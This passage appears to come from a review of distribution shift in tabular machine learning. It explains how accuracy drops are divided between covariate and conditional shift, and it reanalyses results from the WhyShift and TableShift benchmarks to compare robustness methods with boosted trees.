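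A split into two parts is often too coarse to act on, since the covariate part may reflect a change in age, diagnoses or the way a clinic records them. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) instead divides the drop among causal mechanisms. Its method starts from a causal graph, which lists the direct causes of every variable, and treats the distribution of each variable given its causes as a separate mechanism. It can then switch any set of mechanisms from source to target while keeping the rest fixed, and estimate the resulting loss by reweighting source rows.

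The accuracy drop from switching a mechanism depends on which others have already changed. Zhang and colleagues average the drop over every order, which gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. With only p(x) and p(y|x) as mechanisms, there are two orders. In the second worked example, switching p(y|x) lowers accuracy by 0.05 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes last, so its Shapley value is 0.10. The two-mechanism Shapley value uses the plain average of the source and target mixes as its reference, so it matches the DISDE figure here only because DISDE's shared mix happens to equal that average.

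Zhang and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict death in intensive care at four Midwestern hospitals and applied them to four in the South, with 250 target patients. To enlarge the shift, they had reduced the number of older patients in the source data. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and they attributed 0.0108 of this (29.5%) to the age distribution. Retraining with more older patients in the source data cut the performance drop by 36.6%. This is a reasonable check on the method, although the shift was partly artificial.

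The extra detail depends on strong assumptions. The causal graph must be correct, all its variables must be recorded, and the source must contain every kind of case found in the target. Zhang and colleagues show why data alone can't determine the graph. A model can lose exactly as much accuracy when y causes x and only the distribution of y changes as when x causes y and only the distribution of x changes, but a different mechanism is responsible in each case. For census or health tables, the hardest assumption to believe is that no variables are missing.

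### Hierarchical decompositions

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does not need a full causal graph. It first divides the accuracy loss into covariate and conditional parts, using the target mix as the reference for the conditional part, and then scores individual variables within each part. A variable scores highly if a hypothetical shift tied to it would reproduce the pattern of who lost accuracy and by how much. A high score is therefore evidence that the variable explains the loss well, but it does not prove that the variable caused the loss.

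The estimates combine the weights with a second model that predicts the loss from the features, so moderate errors in the weights and the model affect the results less. In simulations, the resulting 90% confidence intervals approached 90% coverage as the samples grew, while intervals from simpler estimates did not.

A neural network trained on 3,000 people in Nebraska to predict public health insurance was 84% accurate there and 66% accurate in Louisiana. By this method, the drop was mainly conditional, and annual income was by far the most important variable, perhaps because the cost of living differs between the states. For a readmission model, covariate shift explained most of the drop in accuracy from 70% for general patients to 53% for heart failure patients at the same hospital. Nearly every feature had a significantly different average in the two groups, but only two diagnoses contributed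 much to the drop, so a list of the features that changed would not have shown which ones mattered.

An average can also hide who is affected. In the second worked example, the target-weighted conditional part is 0.15, although A lost nothing and B lost 0.20. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) test whether any subgroup above a chosen size has lost more than a chosen amount through either kind of shift. If one has, they test whether a shift in a few variables could explain the loss, and flag any explanation the test doesn't reject. With little data, a test rejects few explanations, so a long list of flagged variables may only mean that the sample was small.

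Some analysts treat the conditional part as whatever remains after other explanations have been tested. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) applies this approach to credit scores judged by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which measures how well a score separates borrowers who repay from those who default. KS is not an average over borrowers, so DISDE doesn't apply to it directly. The framework first tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains the fall in KS, then tests covariate shift, and attributes the rest to model degradation. Any error in the first two steps ends up in that remainder, so a lender could replace a sound model because the weights were badly estimated.

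## Which kind of shift costs most accuracy

Liu and colleagues built WhyShift to find out how often a model loses accuracy through covariate shift and how often through conditional shift. They trained models in one state, city or year, tested them in others, and used DISDE to divide each loss between the two kinds of shift. Most of the large losses between US states came mainly from conditional shift. In TableShift, Gardner and colleagues found that the loss tends to grow with the change in the base rate and has no clear relation to their measure of conditional shift. The two findings are compatible, because either kind of shift can change the base rate.

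### Tasks and settings

WhyShift has five datasets. The first three in the table are tasks that Ding and colleagues designed using ACS records, and the other two come from traffic data.

| Task | Rows | Outcome | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Workers over 16 with an income of at least $100 | Income over $50,000 | 9 |
| Public coverage | People under 65 with an income below $30,000 | Public health insurance | 18 |
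| Mobility | People aged 18 to 35 | Same address as a year earlier | 21 |
| Taxi | Rides in New York City, Bogotá, Quito and Mexico City | Ride longer than 30 minutes | 7 |
| Accidents | Road accidents in 14 US states | Long delay | 47 |

The public coverage task leaves out people old enough for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for those aged 65 and over. The mobility task covers only young adults because that makes the outcome harder to predict.

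Each setting in WhyShift has one source and a list of possible targets. For example, one setting trains income models on California and tests them on the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. Of the 22 settings, 18 compare places. Two compare years, with 2010 data from New York or California as the source and data from the same state in 2014, 2017 and 2021 as the targets. Liu and colleagues made the last two by resampling Californians by age.

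In each setting they drew up to 20,000 rows for training, 20,000 for validation and 20,000 from each target for testing (8,000 for the traffic data). They tried 200 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best accuracy on source validation rows. They used the best XGBoost model to divide the loss.

WhyShift differs from TableShift in two ways that affect the results. Its source is always a single place or year, whereas most of TableShift's sources are mixtures. And its domains are places and years, except in the age settings, while TableShift often splits on a personal trait such as disability or body mass index.

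### Seven selected pairs

Liu and colleagues picked seven settings, and one target in each, to cover a wide range of conditional shift. The last two columns of the table show the part of each accuracy drop attributed to conditional shift (the drop times the conditional share) and the rest of the drop.

| Task | Source and target | Drop (points) | Conditional share | Conditional part (points) | Covariate part (points) |
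|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| Mobility | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Public coverage | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| Public coverage | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.8 | 5.6 |
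| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.0 | 11.2 |

The last row is one of the resampled settings. People aged about 25 or under make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target. Both samples come from California and differ only in how they were sampled by age, so the conditional share should be zero. DISDE gives 0%, which is some reason to trust its results in the other rows.

A model can lose many points to covariate shift even when most of its loss comes from conditional shift. The accident model lost 8.6 points to covariate shift, more than the New York model, whose loss was mainly covariate. A developer who read only that the accident model's loss was "60% conditional" might not bother to reweight the source data.

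Some of the drops are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues separately report XGBoost accuracies averaged over ten runs, which give a drop of 13.5 points instead of 16.1 for taxi rides and 7.4 instead of 6.4 for New York.

### The count across all settings

An appendix to the WhyShift paper is more useful for judging how common each kind of shift is, because seven hand-picked pairs can't show this. For each setting, it gives the number of targets on which XGBoost lost more than five points, and the number of those where one kind of shift accounted for more than half of the loss. Adding up these counts by task gives the following totals.

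| Task and type of domain | Sources | Possible pairs | Pairs with a drop over 5 points | Of these, mainly conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, states | 4 | 200 | 69 | 67 |
| Mobility, states | 4 | 200 | 99 | 84 |
| Public coverage, states | 4 | 200 | 115 | 104 |
| Taxi, cities | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Accidents, states (without California as source) | 3 | 39 | 25 | 12 |
| Public coverage, years | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
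| Income, resampled by age | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The accident row omits California because the appendix lists 31 large drops for it, but that setting has only 13 targets, so at least one of the printed numbers must be wrong. Liu and colleagues class the setting as mainly covariate shift, which they say accounts for 22 of the 31 drops.

For census tasks between states, 255 of the 283 large drops (90%) come mainly from conditional shift. This pattern doesn't hold across the whole suite. The accident drops are about evenly divided between conditional and covariate shift even without California, and all four large drops between years come mainly from covariate shift. Liu and colleagues write that, among natural shifts, covariate shift is prominent only over time, but by their own counts it is also the main cause of most large accident drops when the source is California, Florida or Minnesota.

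The last two columns omit about half of the possible pairs, because the model lost five points or less on them. An income model trained in California lost more than that on only 14 of its 50 targets. So the evidence shows that large losses between states usually come from conditional shift, but not that moving a model to another state usually causes a large loss.

Which kind of shift dominates also depends heavily on the source state. In the mobility task, all 17 large drops for models trained on Pennsylvania data came mainly from conditional shift, compared with 9 of 17 for models trained on California data. In the accident task, the figures were 7 of 7 for Texas and 2 of 7 for Florida.

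The pairs in a setting are not independent observations, because they share one set of source rows and one trained model, and a peculiarity in either affects every pair. Targets also recur across settings. Puerto Rico, for example, appears in all twelve settings that compare states on a census task. The 283 large drops come from only twelve sources, so a confidence interval that treated them as 283 separate experiments would be much too narrow.

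### The 169 pairs

Across the seven selected settings, Liu and colleagues report 169 source-target pairs with drops over eight points. According to their main text, conditional shift accounts for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs, and for more than 60% of it in 70.2%. In their introduction, however, they write that 80% of 169 pairs, apparently the same ones, are primarily conditional. Namkoong, one of the WhyShift researchers, repeats the 80% figure in the slides *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*. One slide applies it to 169 pairs without mentioning a minimum drop, and another applies it to 169 pairs with significant losses.

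The denominator can't be right. Another appendix counts 169 as the number of all possible pairs in these settings, large drop or not:

50 + 50 + 3 + 50 + 13 + 3 = 169

These are the targets for income, mobility, taxi, public coverage between states, accidents, and public coverage between years. According to the counts in the appendix, at most 124 pairs in the seven settings lost more than five points, even including the 31 impossible ones, and fewer can have lost more than eight.

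The percentages don't fit a total of 169 pairs either. If 147 pairs were mainly conditional, the share would be 87.0%, and with 148 it would be 87.6%, so no whole number of pairs gives 87.2%. Among totals up to 124, only 47 and 94 can produce both 87.2% (41 of 47 or 82 of 94) and 70.2% (33 of 47 or 66 of 94). The headline therefore probably describes 47 or 94 pairs.

The 80% may come from a count that uses a different threshold and a different set of pairs from those in the text. Across all 22 settings, including the faulty California entry, the appendix lists 350 drops of more than five points, and 280 of them (exactly 80%) are mainly conditional.

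Conditional shift has a majority under any of these readings, but a less decisive one than 87.2% suggests. In about 17% of the pairs, it accounts for between 50% and 60% of the accuracy loss. That share depends on the reference mix and on the classifier that estimates the weights, so another reasonable analysis could move some of those pairs below half.

A minimum drop makes sense for this kind of count because the share is the conditional part divided by the total drop. When the total is close to zero, a small error in either part can change the share enormously. The share can also be negative or above 100% when the two shifts move accuracy in opposite directions. But the minimum excludes pairs in which a covariate gain cancels a large conditional loss, so the counts show what causes large drops, not how often conditional shift occurs.

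In August 2025, Liu and colleagues released an expanded version of the study, with eight datasets, 172 source-target pairs and 45 methods. That is three more datasets and three more pairs than the original, which is consistent with each new dataset adding one pair and with 169 being the original total. They still find that conditional shift is the most prevalent kind. Namkoong (2025) lists the expanded paper, now called *Rethinking distribution shifts*, as under second-round review at *Management Science*.

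### Relative regret

A drop in accuracy doesn't show how much a developer could gain by training on target data. For this, Liu and colleagues use relative regret:

relative regret = E_Q[loss of f_P] / min E_Q[loss of f] − 1

f_P is the best model for the source, and the minimum is over all models f of the same class, such as all XGBoost models. Both averages are error rates. If the source-trained model makes 30 mistakes per 100 target rows and the best model for the target makes 20, the relative regret is 50%.

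The shift gap compares one model in two places, and relative regret compares two models in one place. A simple identity connects them:

drop = (target error of f_P − lowest target error) + (lowest target error − source error of f_P)

Better training could recover the part in the first brackets. The rest is the change in how hard the outcome is to predict, which no model of that class can recover.

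The two-group example shows how much the measures can differ. Group A is 75% of the population throughout, and the rule trained on source data predicts 0 in A and 1 in B.

| Distribution | Outcome rates in A and B | Error of the source rule | Lowest possible error | Drop in accuracy | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.20, 0.60 | 25% | 25% | none | 0% |
| Target, outcome rates raised | 0.40, 0.80 | 35% | 35% | 10 points | 0% |
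| Target, outcome rates halved | 0.10, 0.30 | 25% | 15% | none | 67% |

Both targets have a pure conditional shift, but only the one with halved rates needs a new rule. Accuracy doesn't change there, yet predicting 0 for everybody would remove two fifths of the mistakes. A monitoring system that tracked only accuracy would miss this target and raise an alarm for the other one, where retraining can't improve the decisions.

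California and Puerto Rico resemble the halved-rates case. In the income data, 41.1% of workers in California earn more than $50,000, compared with 10.6% in Puerto Rico. Answering "no" for every Puerto Rican worker would give an error of 10.6%, so the best possible error is 10.6% or less. The XGBoost model trained on California data is right 71.7% of the time in Puerto Rico, an error of 28.3%, so its relative regret is at least 167%.

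The model's accuracy fell by only about ten points between California and Puerto Rico because this outcome is easier to predict in Puerto Rico. Its error in California was 18.6%, at least eight points above the lowest error in Puerto Rico. Training on suitable Puerto Rican data could therefore raise accuracy there by at least 17.7 points, considerably more than the model had lost.

In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues reported a drop of 9.9 points from California to South Dakota, 65% of it conditional. This is nearly the same drop as in Puerto Rico, but the California model is a much worse choice for Puerto Rico than for South Dakota. In South Dakota it is about 72% accurate, while XGBoost trained there reaches 80.5%. The relative regret is therefore about 45%, or somewhat more if a larger sample would give a better local model.

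Liu and colleagues also use relative regret to argue that earlier tabular benchmarks contain little conditional shift. They trained models on the largest demographic group and tested them on the smallest in five datasets that researchers had used to compare such groups, including two of the ACS tasks. In one dataset this meant training on white men and testing on non-white women. Relative regret was small in all five, and they infer that p(y|x) is largely the same across the groups.

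This inference is too strong, because low regret shows only that the source model's yes-or-no decisions are still nearly the best ones. The probabilities behind them may have changed. In the raised-rates case, everyone's chance of the outcome is 20 percentage points higher, but regret is zero because no group's rate crosses one half.

High regret is better evidence of conditional shift, because a model that makes the best decision for every kind of person in the source still does so for those people under a pure covariate shift. But regret can also arise when a real model has seen too few examples of people who are common in the target.

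### Base-rate changes in TableShift

Gardner and colleagues compared the shift gap with measures of the change in the base rate, in p(x) (covariate shift) and in p(y|x) (conditional shift). Only the change in the base rate was clearly related to the gap, with a correlation of about 0.7 across 19 types of model and 15 tasks. The result therefore doesn't show whether covariate or conditional shift reduces accuracy more.

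Some of the correlation is arithmetic. Suppose the target differs from the source by a strict label shift, in which the features of people with a given outcome stay the same. The model then identifies the same share of people who have the outcome (its sensitivity) and the same share of people who don't (its specificity). If the base rate changes by Δ, the shift gap is

Δ_Acc = Δ × (sensitivity − specificity)

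A change in the base rate alone does not affect a model's accuracy if its sensitivity and specificity are equal. A model that predicts "no" for everyone has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so it loses one percentage point of accuracy for every percentage point by which the outcome becomes more common. TableShift's blood lead task is almost exactly the latter case.

When an outcome is uncommon, models tuned for accuracy usually have higher specificity than sensitivity, so they lose accuracy if the outcome becomes more common and gain accuracy if it becomes rarer. Gardner and colleagues looked for splits with a loss of accuracy, which would favour targets where the outcome is more common, as it is in those for food stamps, readmission, public insurance, hypertension and blood lead. This selection may have strengthened the correlation.

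The correlation also depends heavily on a few tasks. The four with the largest base-rate changes (public insurance, HELOC, ASSISTments and college completion) also have the four largest accuracy gaps. Among the other tasks, the correlation is weaker. The rate of hypertension rises by 18 points and the tuned boosted trees lose 4.4 points of accuracy, while the rate of raised blood lead rises by only 5 points and they lose 5.1.

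Gardner and colleagues also report that source accuracy and the base-rate change together explain over 99% of the variance in target accuracy. (They give the R² as 0.993 in one place and 0.996 in another.) This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.7, which means that the base-rate change explains about half of the variance in the gap. Source accuracy would have to explain nearly all of the rest.

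The figure would be less surprising if the regression had no intercept, because standard software then measures variance around zero instead of around the average, and almost any sensible prediction gets a high score. For example, suppose target accuracies are around 75%. The root-mean-square gap across TableShift's 15 tasks is 12 points, so predicting that no model loses any accuracy would score 1 − 12²/75², or about 0.97. In any case, the regression has only 15 values of base-rate change, because all the models on a task share the same one.

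Gardner and colleagues also make the exploratory suggestion that covariate shift, more than conditional shift, may cause any gaps that source accuracy and the base rate leave unexplained. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.99 between changes in p(x) and changes in a model's predictions from source to target. But a fixed model computes its predictions from the features alone, so a pure conditional shift can't change the distribution of those predictions, even if it ruins the model's accuracy. A strong correlation is therefore to be expected whichever shift caused the loss.

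### Two causes of the same base-rate change

A change in the base rate can itself be divided into a covariate and a conditional part, much as DISDE divides a loss:

q(y) − p(y) = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) p(y|x) + Σ q(x) (q(y|x) − p(y|x))

The first sum is the change in the base rate that the new mix of people would have caused if their outcome rates had stayed the same. The second is the change in outcome rates, averaged over the people in the target. In the two-group example, the whole rise in the base rate comes from the first sum when A and B swap shares, and from the second when the outcome rates go up.

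Those two targets have the same base rate and the same accuracy, so they would fall on the same point in a plot of accuracy gap against base-rate change, like the one in the TableShift paper. Yet DISDE would attribute none of the accuracy loss to conditional shift in one target and all of it in the other. TableShift's correlation can therefore hold whether its losses come mostly from covariate shift, mostly from conditional shift or from a mixture, so it isn't evidence against WhyShift's result.

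WhyShift has a real example of each case. From California to Puerto Rico, the share of workers earning over $50,000 falls by about 30 points, although the two populations have a similar make-up by race and sex. Conditional shift accounts for 89% of the accuracy loss. The share presumably also changes a good deal from younger to older Californians, rising because few people under 25 earn that much, but conditional shift accounts for none of the loss there.

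A strict label shift doesn't fit the Puerto Rican case. If the California model had the same sensitivity and specificity in both places, it would have to identify essentially every high earner and misclassify nearly a third of everyone else to be 81.4% accurate in California and 71.7% accurate in Puerto Rico. A model tuned for accuracy in California is very unlikely to behave like that. It more probably predicts a high income wrongly for many Puerto Ricans whose recorded education, job and hours would have meant a high income in California. A correction that assumes a strict label shift would therefore start from the wrong premise here, despite the large change in base rate.

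A change in the base rate is still a useful warning of conditional shift. *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* studies which summary statistics of a dataset signal this kind of shift, and finds that class concentration, a measure of how unevenly the rows are divided between outcomes, is among the most effective. This fits the view that a change in the base rate is a symptom of conditional shift.

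Shifts in p(y|x) of similar size can have very different effects on accuracy, which can also explain why TableShift's gaps are only weakly related to its measure of conditional shift. In the two-group example, the raised-rates target has a conditional shift of 0.10, measured by KL divergence, and the source rule loses ten points of accuracy. The halved-rates target has a shift of 0.07, and the rule loses nothing. DISDE avoids this problem by measuring the loss in accuracy directly. With only 15 tasks, TableShift's measure of shift size could easily miss a real effect.

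The two suites also cover different shifts, so their losses may have different causes. WhyShift has no medical data, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. Feng and colleagues found that covariate shift explained most of the loss when a readmission model moved from general patients to heart failure patients. There is therefore no good reason to assume that the 90% figure for census tasks holds in hospitals.

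Applying DISDE, the method of Cai and colleagues, to TableShift would show which kind of shift reduces accuracy most for some tasks but not all. In the public insurance task, DISDE has no valid answer if disability is a column in the table, because the source and target populations then don't overlap. Removing the column may make them overlap, but any effect of disability on insurance that the other columns don't capture then counts as conditional shift.

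## How robustness methods score against boosted trees

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the source rows, so a model can score well while predicting poorly for people who are rare in the source and common in the target. Robustness methods change what training minimizes, or how much each row counts, to reduce the loss after a shift. TableShift and WhyShift compare these methods, given no target data, with boosted trees. The methods do not consistently beat the trees in either suite.

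### Minimizing a worst-case average

Write ℓ_i for a model's loss on row i of n training rows. Ordinary training gives every row a weight of 1/n. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the highest weighted average that a chosen set of weights allows:

max Σ q_i ℓ_i, over all allowed weights q that add up to 1

Each choice of weights amounts to a slightly different population, and the whole collection is called the ambiguity set. The two common versions of DRO differ in which weights they allow. CVaR DRO (for conditional value at risk) caps every weight at 1/(αn), which makes the maximum equal to the average loss of the worst share α of the rows. Chi-square DRO limits the total departure from equal weights:

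(1/n) Σ (n q_i − 1)² ≤ ρ

Suppose four rows have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, which average 0.4. CVaR DRO with α = 0.5 uses the average of the worst half, 0.65, so it gives the last two rows a weight of 50% each and ignores the others. Chi-square DRO with ρ = 0.5 also gives 0.65, but with weights of 10%, 15%, 20% and 55%. As long as no weight reaches zero, the worst-case loss in chi-square DRO equals the average loss plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the losses, so it penalizes uneven losses.

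The weights change during training as the losses change. DRO gives extra weight to all rows with high losses, whether they come from a neglected part of the population or have outcomes that are unpredictable or wrongly recorded. WhyShift therefore includes variants that set aside the rows with the largest losses.

Group DRO minimizes the highest average loss among groups of rows. If the first and last of the four rows come from domain A and the middle two from domain B, the domain averages are 0.55 and 0.25, and Group DRO tries to lower the 0.55. In practice, the software keeps a weight for each group and raises it whenever that group's loss is high. The worst-domain loss is an upper limit on the loss for any mixture of the training domains, but it doesn't limit the loss on a domain outside them, where p(y|x) may be different.

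### Penalties on differences between domains

Domain generalization methods keep the average loss and add a penalty for differences between the training domains. With R_d for the average loss in domain d, Risk Extrapolation (VREx) minimizes

average of R_d + β × variance of R_d

In the example this is 0.4 + β × 0.0225, or 0.625 if β is 10. A model can lower this total without reducing its loss in any domain. If its loss in domain B rose from 0.25 to 0.55, the variance would fall to zero and the total would fall to 0.55.

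Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) looks for features of the data whose best use is the same in every domain. The usual version minimizes

Σ [R_d + λ (dR_d/dw)²], summed over domains, at w = 1

where w multiplies all of the model's scores. If the derivative is zero in every domain, none of them would gain from slightly stronger or weaker predictions. Suppose a column predicts the outcome strongly in one state and weakly in another. A model that relies on it will be too cautious in the first state and too confident in the second, so it pays the penalty in both. The penalty favours columns with a stable relation to the outcome.

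Feature alignment methods apply to a neural network's hidden features, the numbers it computes from the columns before making its prediction. They minimize the average loss plus λ times a distance between the domains' hidden features, and differ in how they measure that distance. CORAL (correlation alignment) compares how the hidden features vary together. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) compares their whole distributions using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two rows are. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) replaces the fixed distance with a second network trained to predict each row's domain from the hidden features, and trains the first network to make those predictions fail.

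Aligning hidden features across domains causes errors when the domains have different base rates. If the features have the same distribution in every domain, the model predicts "yes" for the same share of people in each. With base rates of 20% and 60% in two domains, the model's error rates in those domains must then add up to at least 40 percentage points.

TableShift also includes Inter-Domain MixUp, which trains on blends of two rows from different domains, with their outcomes blended in the same proportions.

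### Reweighting rows and outcome classes

Imbalance methods weight or discard rows according to the size of their class or group. With 90 negative rows and 10 positive ones, reweighting counts each positive row nine times as heavily as each negative one, while subsampling discards 80 negative rows. WhyShift applies both methods to outcome classes and to groups, grouping rows by sex on census tasks and by hour of the day on traffic tasks. Another of its imbalance methods, Just Train Twice (JTT), trains a model, then trains again with extra weight on the rows the first model got wrong.

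WhyShift also tests fairness methods. Some constrain training so that, for example, men and women receive positive predictions equally often, and others adjust a finished model's predictions. Researchers designed these methods to reduce disparities within one population. It is an open question whether a model with smaller disparities also performs well when applied to another state.

Label-shift methods are designed for a change in the base rate. TableShift includes a version of Group DRO with the outcome classes as groups, and an adversarial method that minimizes the loss under the worst reweighting of the classes. Reducing the larger of the two class losses tends to bring sensitivity and specificity closer together, which limits the effect of a strict label shift on accuracy. It also lowers source accuracy when the outcome is uncommon. On TableShift's food stamps task, the accuracy of Group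 DRO over outcome classes fell from 77.1% in the source to 75.2% in the target. An ordinary neural network had a larger drop, from 84.1% to 81.5%, but was still 6.3 points more accurate in the target.

### TableShift's comparison

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods: XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, a plain multilayer perceptron (MLP, a basic neural network), five neural networks designed for tables, and ten robustness methods. They ran 100 tuning trials per method on each task and judged the trials by accuracy on source validation data.

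The DRO methods all trained an MLP because their algorithms need a model whose loss changes smoothly with its parameters, and boosted trees don't meet that requirement. A gap between DRO and XGBoost may therefore come from the objective, the kind of model, or both, while comparing DRO with the plain MLP isolates the effect of the objective.

No method consistently beat the boosted trees. Gardner and colleagues expressed each target accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy any method reached on that task. CatBoost averaged 99.4%, XGBoost and LightGBM 96.4%, Group DRO 96.2%, the plain MLP 96.1%, IRM 91.0% and VREx 87.6%.

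They also reported what they called weak evidence that several robustness methods narrow the gap between source and target accuracy, though by losing source accuracy rather than gaining target accuracy. The evidence is even weaker than that, because the methods' averages don't all cover the same tasks. Ten tasks have several training domains, but the domain methods ran on only nine of them. The missing task is ASSISTments, where about 700 training schools made these methods impractical. It also has the largest accuracy losses, about 35 points for boosted trees, so it adds about three points to the average drop of every method that ran on it but nothing to that of the domain methods.

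The appendix gives accuracies for each task, so the averages can be recalculated on the nine shared tasks:

| Method | Published source (%) | Published target (%) | Published drop | Source, nine tasks (%) | Target, nine tasks (%) | Drop, nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 86.2 | 79.4 | 6.8 | 85.3 | 81.8 | 3.5 |
| XGBoost | 85.7 | 78.3 | 7.4 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 4.5 |
| LightGBM | 85.6 | 78.1 | 7.5 | 84.7 | 80.3 | 4.4 |
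| MLP | 84.5 | 77.4 | 7.1 | 83.5 | 79.5 | 4.0 |
| DRO (CVaR or chi-square) | 84.3 | 77.3 | 7.0 | 83.3 | 79.4 | 3.9 |
| Group DRO over outcome classes | 82.9 | 75.9 | 7.0 | 81.8 | 78.0 | 3.8 |
| Adversarial label method | 83.4 | 79.2 | 4.2 | 83.4 | 79.2 | 4.2 |
| Group DRO over domains | 83.2 | 79.1 | 4.1 | 83.2 | 79.1 | 4.1 |
| CORAL | 82.4 | 77.7 | 4.7 | 82.4 | 77.7 | 4.7 |
| MMD | 82.5 | 77.4 | 5.1 | 82.5 | 77.4 | 5.1 |
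| DANN | 81.6 | 77.0 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 77.0 | 4.6 |
| MixUp | 80.7 | 75.2 | 5.5 | 80.7 | 75.2 | 5.5 |
| IRM | 80.0 | 74.9 | 5.1 | 80.0 | 74.9 | 5.1 |
| VREx | 78.6 | 72.0 | 6.6 | 78.6 | 72.0 | 6.6 |

On the same nine tasks, the narrowing disappears. CatBoost has the smallest drop in the table and the highest accuracy in both source and target. Every method that uses domain labels has a larger drop than the plain MLP. DRO and Group DRO over outcome classes have slightly smaller drops than the MLP, but both are less accurate than it in the target. The robustness methods do lose source accuracy, as Gardner and colleagues describe, and on these tasks they gain almost nothing in return.

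None of the seven methods that use domain labels reached CatBoost's target accuracy on any of the nine tasks. Income was the only one of all fifteen tasks where a robustness method had higher target accuracy than all three boosted-tree libraries, at 81.9% against 81.4% for CatBoost. FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables, scored 81.8% on income with ordinary training, so the robust objective may not explain the gain.

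FT-Transformer also matches CatBoost's published target average of 79.4%, but its average leaves out the two intensive care tasks, where thousands of columns made the model impractical. On the seven tasks other than ASSISTments that both models completed, FT-Transformer averaged 82.3% in the target and CatBoost averaged 82.7%.

The result is less secure for XGBoost and LightGBM than for CatBoost. Much of their lead comes from predicting the length of intensive care stays, where XGBoost scored 66.9% in the target and the MLP 54.4%. Without the two intensive care tasks, the average target scores are 82.0% for the MLP, 81.8% for DRO, 81.4% for Group DRO over domains, 81.3% for XGBoost and 81.2% for LightGBM. Whether a new method beats boosted trees can therefore depend on which boosted tree model it is compared with, since a method that scored a point more than XGBoost on the nine tasks would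 still trail CatBoost.

### Failed training and noisy tuning

Several of the robustness methods appear to have learned almost nothing on some tasks. For predicting death in intensive care, a rule that always picks the source's more common outcome is 91.5% accurate in the source and 87.6% in the target, and most of the neural networks have exactly these scores. IRM's accuracy is within half a point of this rule's on five of the nine tasks, and VREx's is on six. On unemployment, VREx is 87.3% accurate in the source, where always answering "no" would be 96.6% accurate. These scores are probably due to failed training or a poor range of settings. They are good evidence that IRM and VREx are hard to use on tables, but weak evidence about how well either could do with careful tuning.

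Even XGBoost scores the same as a constant prediction on the home equity loan task, and nearly every method does on the blood lead and sepsis tasks. These tasks therefore do little to distinguish the methods.

Differences of a point or so on a single task can also come from luck in tuning, because results vary with the random seed. Gardner and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for five methods on three tasks. On college completion, LightGBM's target accuracy was 82.2%, 83.9% and 83.7% in three runs.

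To see whether a robust objective does better with a stronger model than an MLP, Gardner and colleagues tried Group DRO with three other neural networks on five tasks. Two of the tasks have only one training domain. If the groups were domains, Group DRO is the same as ordinary training on those two, so only the other three tasks are informative. In the nine comparisons on those three, Group DRO raised target accuracy in three, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one. All three gains were on voting, and the largest was 1.1 points. The largest loss was 4.4 points, on college completion. Gardner and colleagues suggest that Group DRO may mainly help weak models.

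### WhyShift's comparison

For WhyShift, Liu and colleagues tested 22 methods with 200 configurations each and used the same selection rule. Their design partly fills a gap in TableShift's, because the imbalance and fairness methods use XGBoost as their base model and can each be compared with ordinary XGBoost. The five DRO methods again use an MLP. WhyShift leaves out IRM, VREx and the feature alignment methods because their penalties need several training domains, and each WhyShift source is a single place or period. Neither suite's original comparison includes a tabular foundation model.

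Tree ensembles, here including random forests, XGBoost and LightGBM, had competitive target accuracy in six of the seven selected settings. But their accuracy fell from source to target at least as much as that of other methods. Liu and colleagues conclude that the trees aren't more robust, and that their better target accuracy may come simply from fitting the source better.

The DRO methods were competitive in three settings: mobility from Mississippi to Hawaii, taxi rides from New York City to Bogotá, and income from younger to older Californians. They did worse in the other four. The type of shift doesn't explain this pattern, because the loss comes entirely from conditional shift in the taxi setting and entirely from covariate shift in the age setting. DRO's results also varied greatly with the configuration. Liu and colleagues found that DRO improved notably when they chose configurations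 using target outcomes, but a developer without those outcomes would have no reliable way to find the good configurations.

The imbalance and fairness methods performed about as well as ordinary XGBoost, with no clear benefit in target accuracy or the size of the drop. This is the most direct test of the two suites' reweighting methods because they also use XGBoost as their base model. But the result applies only to the groups that Liu and colleagues chose. Balancing men and women in California does little to prepare a model for Puerto Rico if both sexes' incomes depend on education and occupation differently there.

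One objection to both comparisons is that choosing configurations by average source accuracy disadvantages methods designed to give up some of that accuracy. Tuning this way tends to pick the settings closest to ordinary training. Liu and colleagues tested this objection on income prediction from California to Puerto Rico by choosing configurations by two other criteria, the smallest accuracy gap between subgroups and the highest accuracy in the worst subgroup. Neither made a significant difference, so the objection does not seem to explain the result in that setting, the only one they tested.

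*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the expanded 2025 version of the study, covers 90,000 configurations and again finds that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. It also finds that DRO's performance depends more on the underlying model, such as LightGBM, and how its settings are chosen than on the shape or size of the ambiguity set. TableShift's averages are consistent with this. On the nine shared tasks, replacing the MLP with CatBoost raises target accuracy by 2.2 points, while changing the MLP's objective to DRO lowers it by 0.2.

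### Training on causal features only

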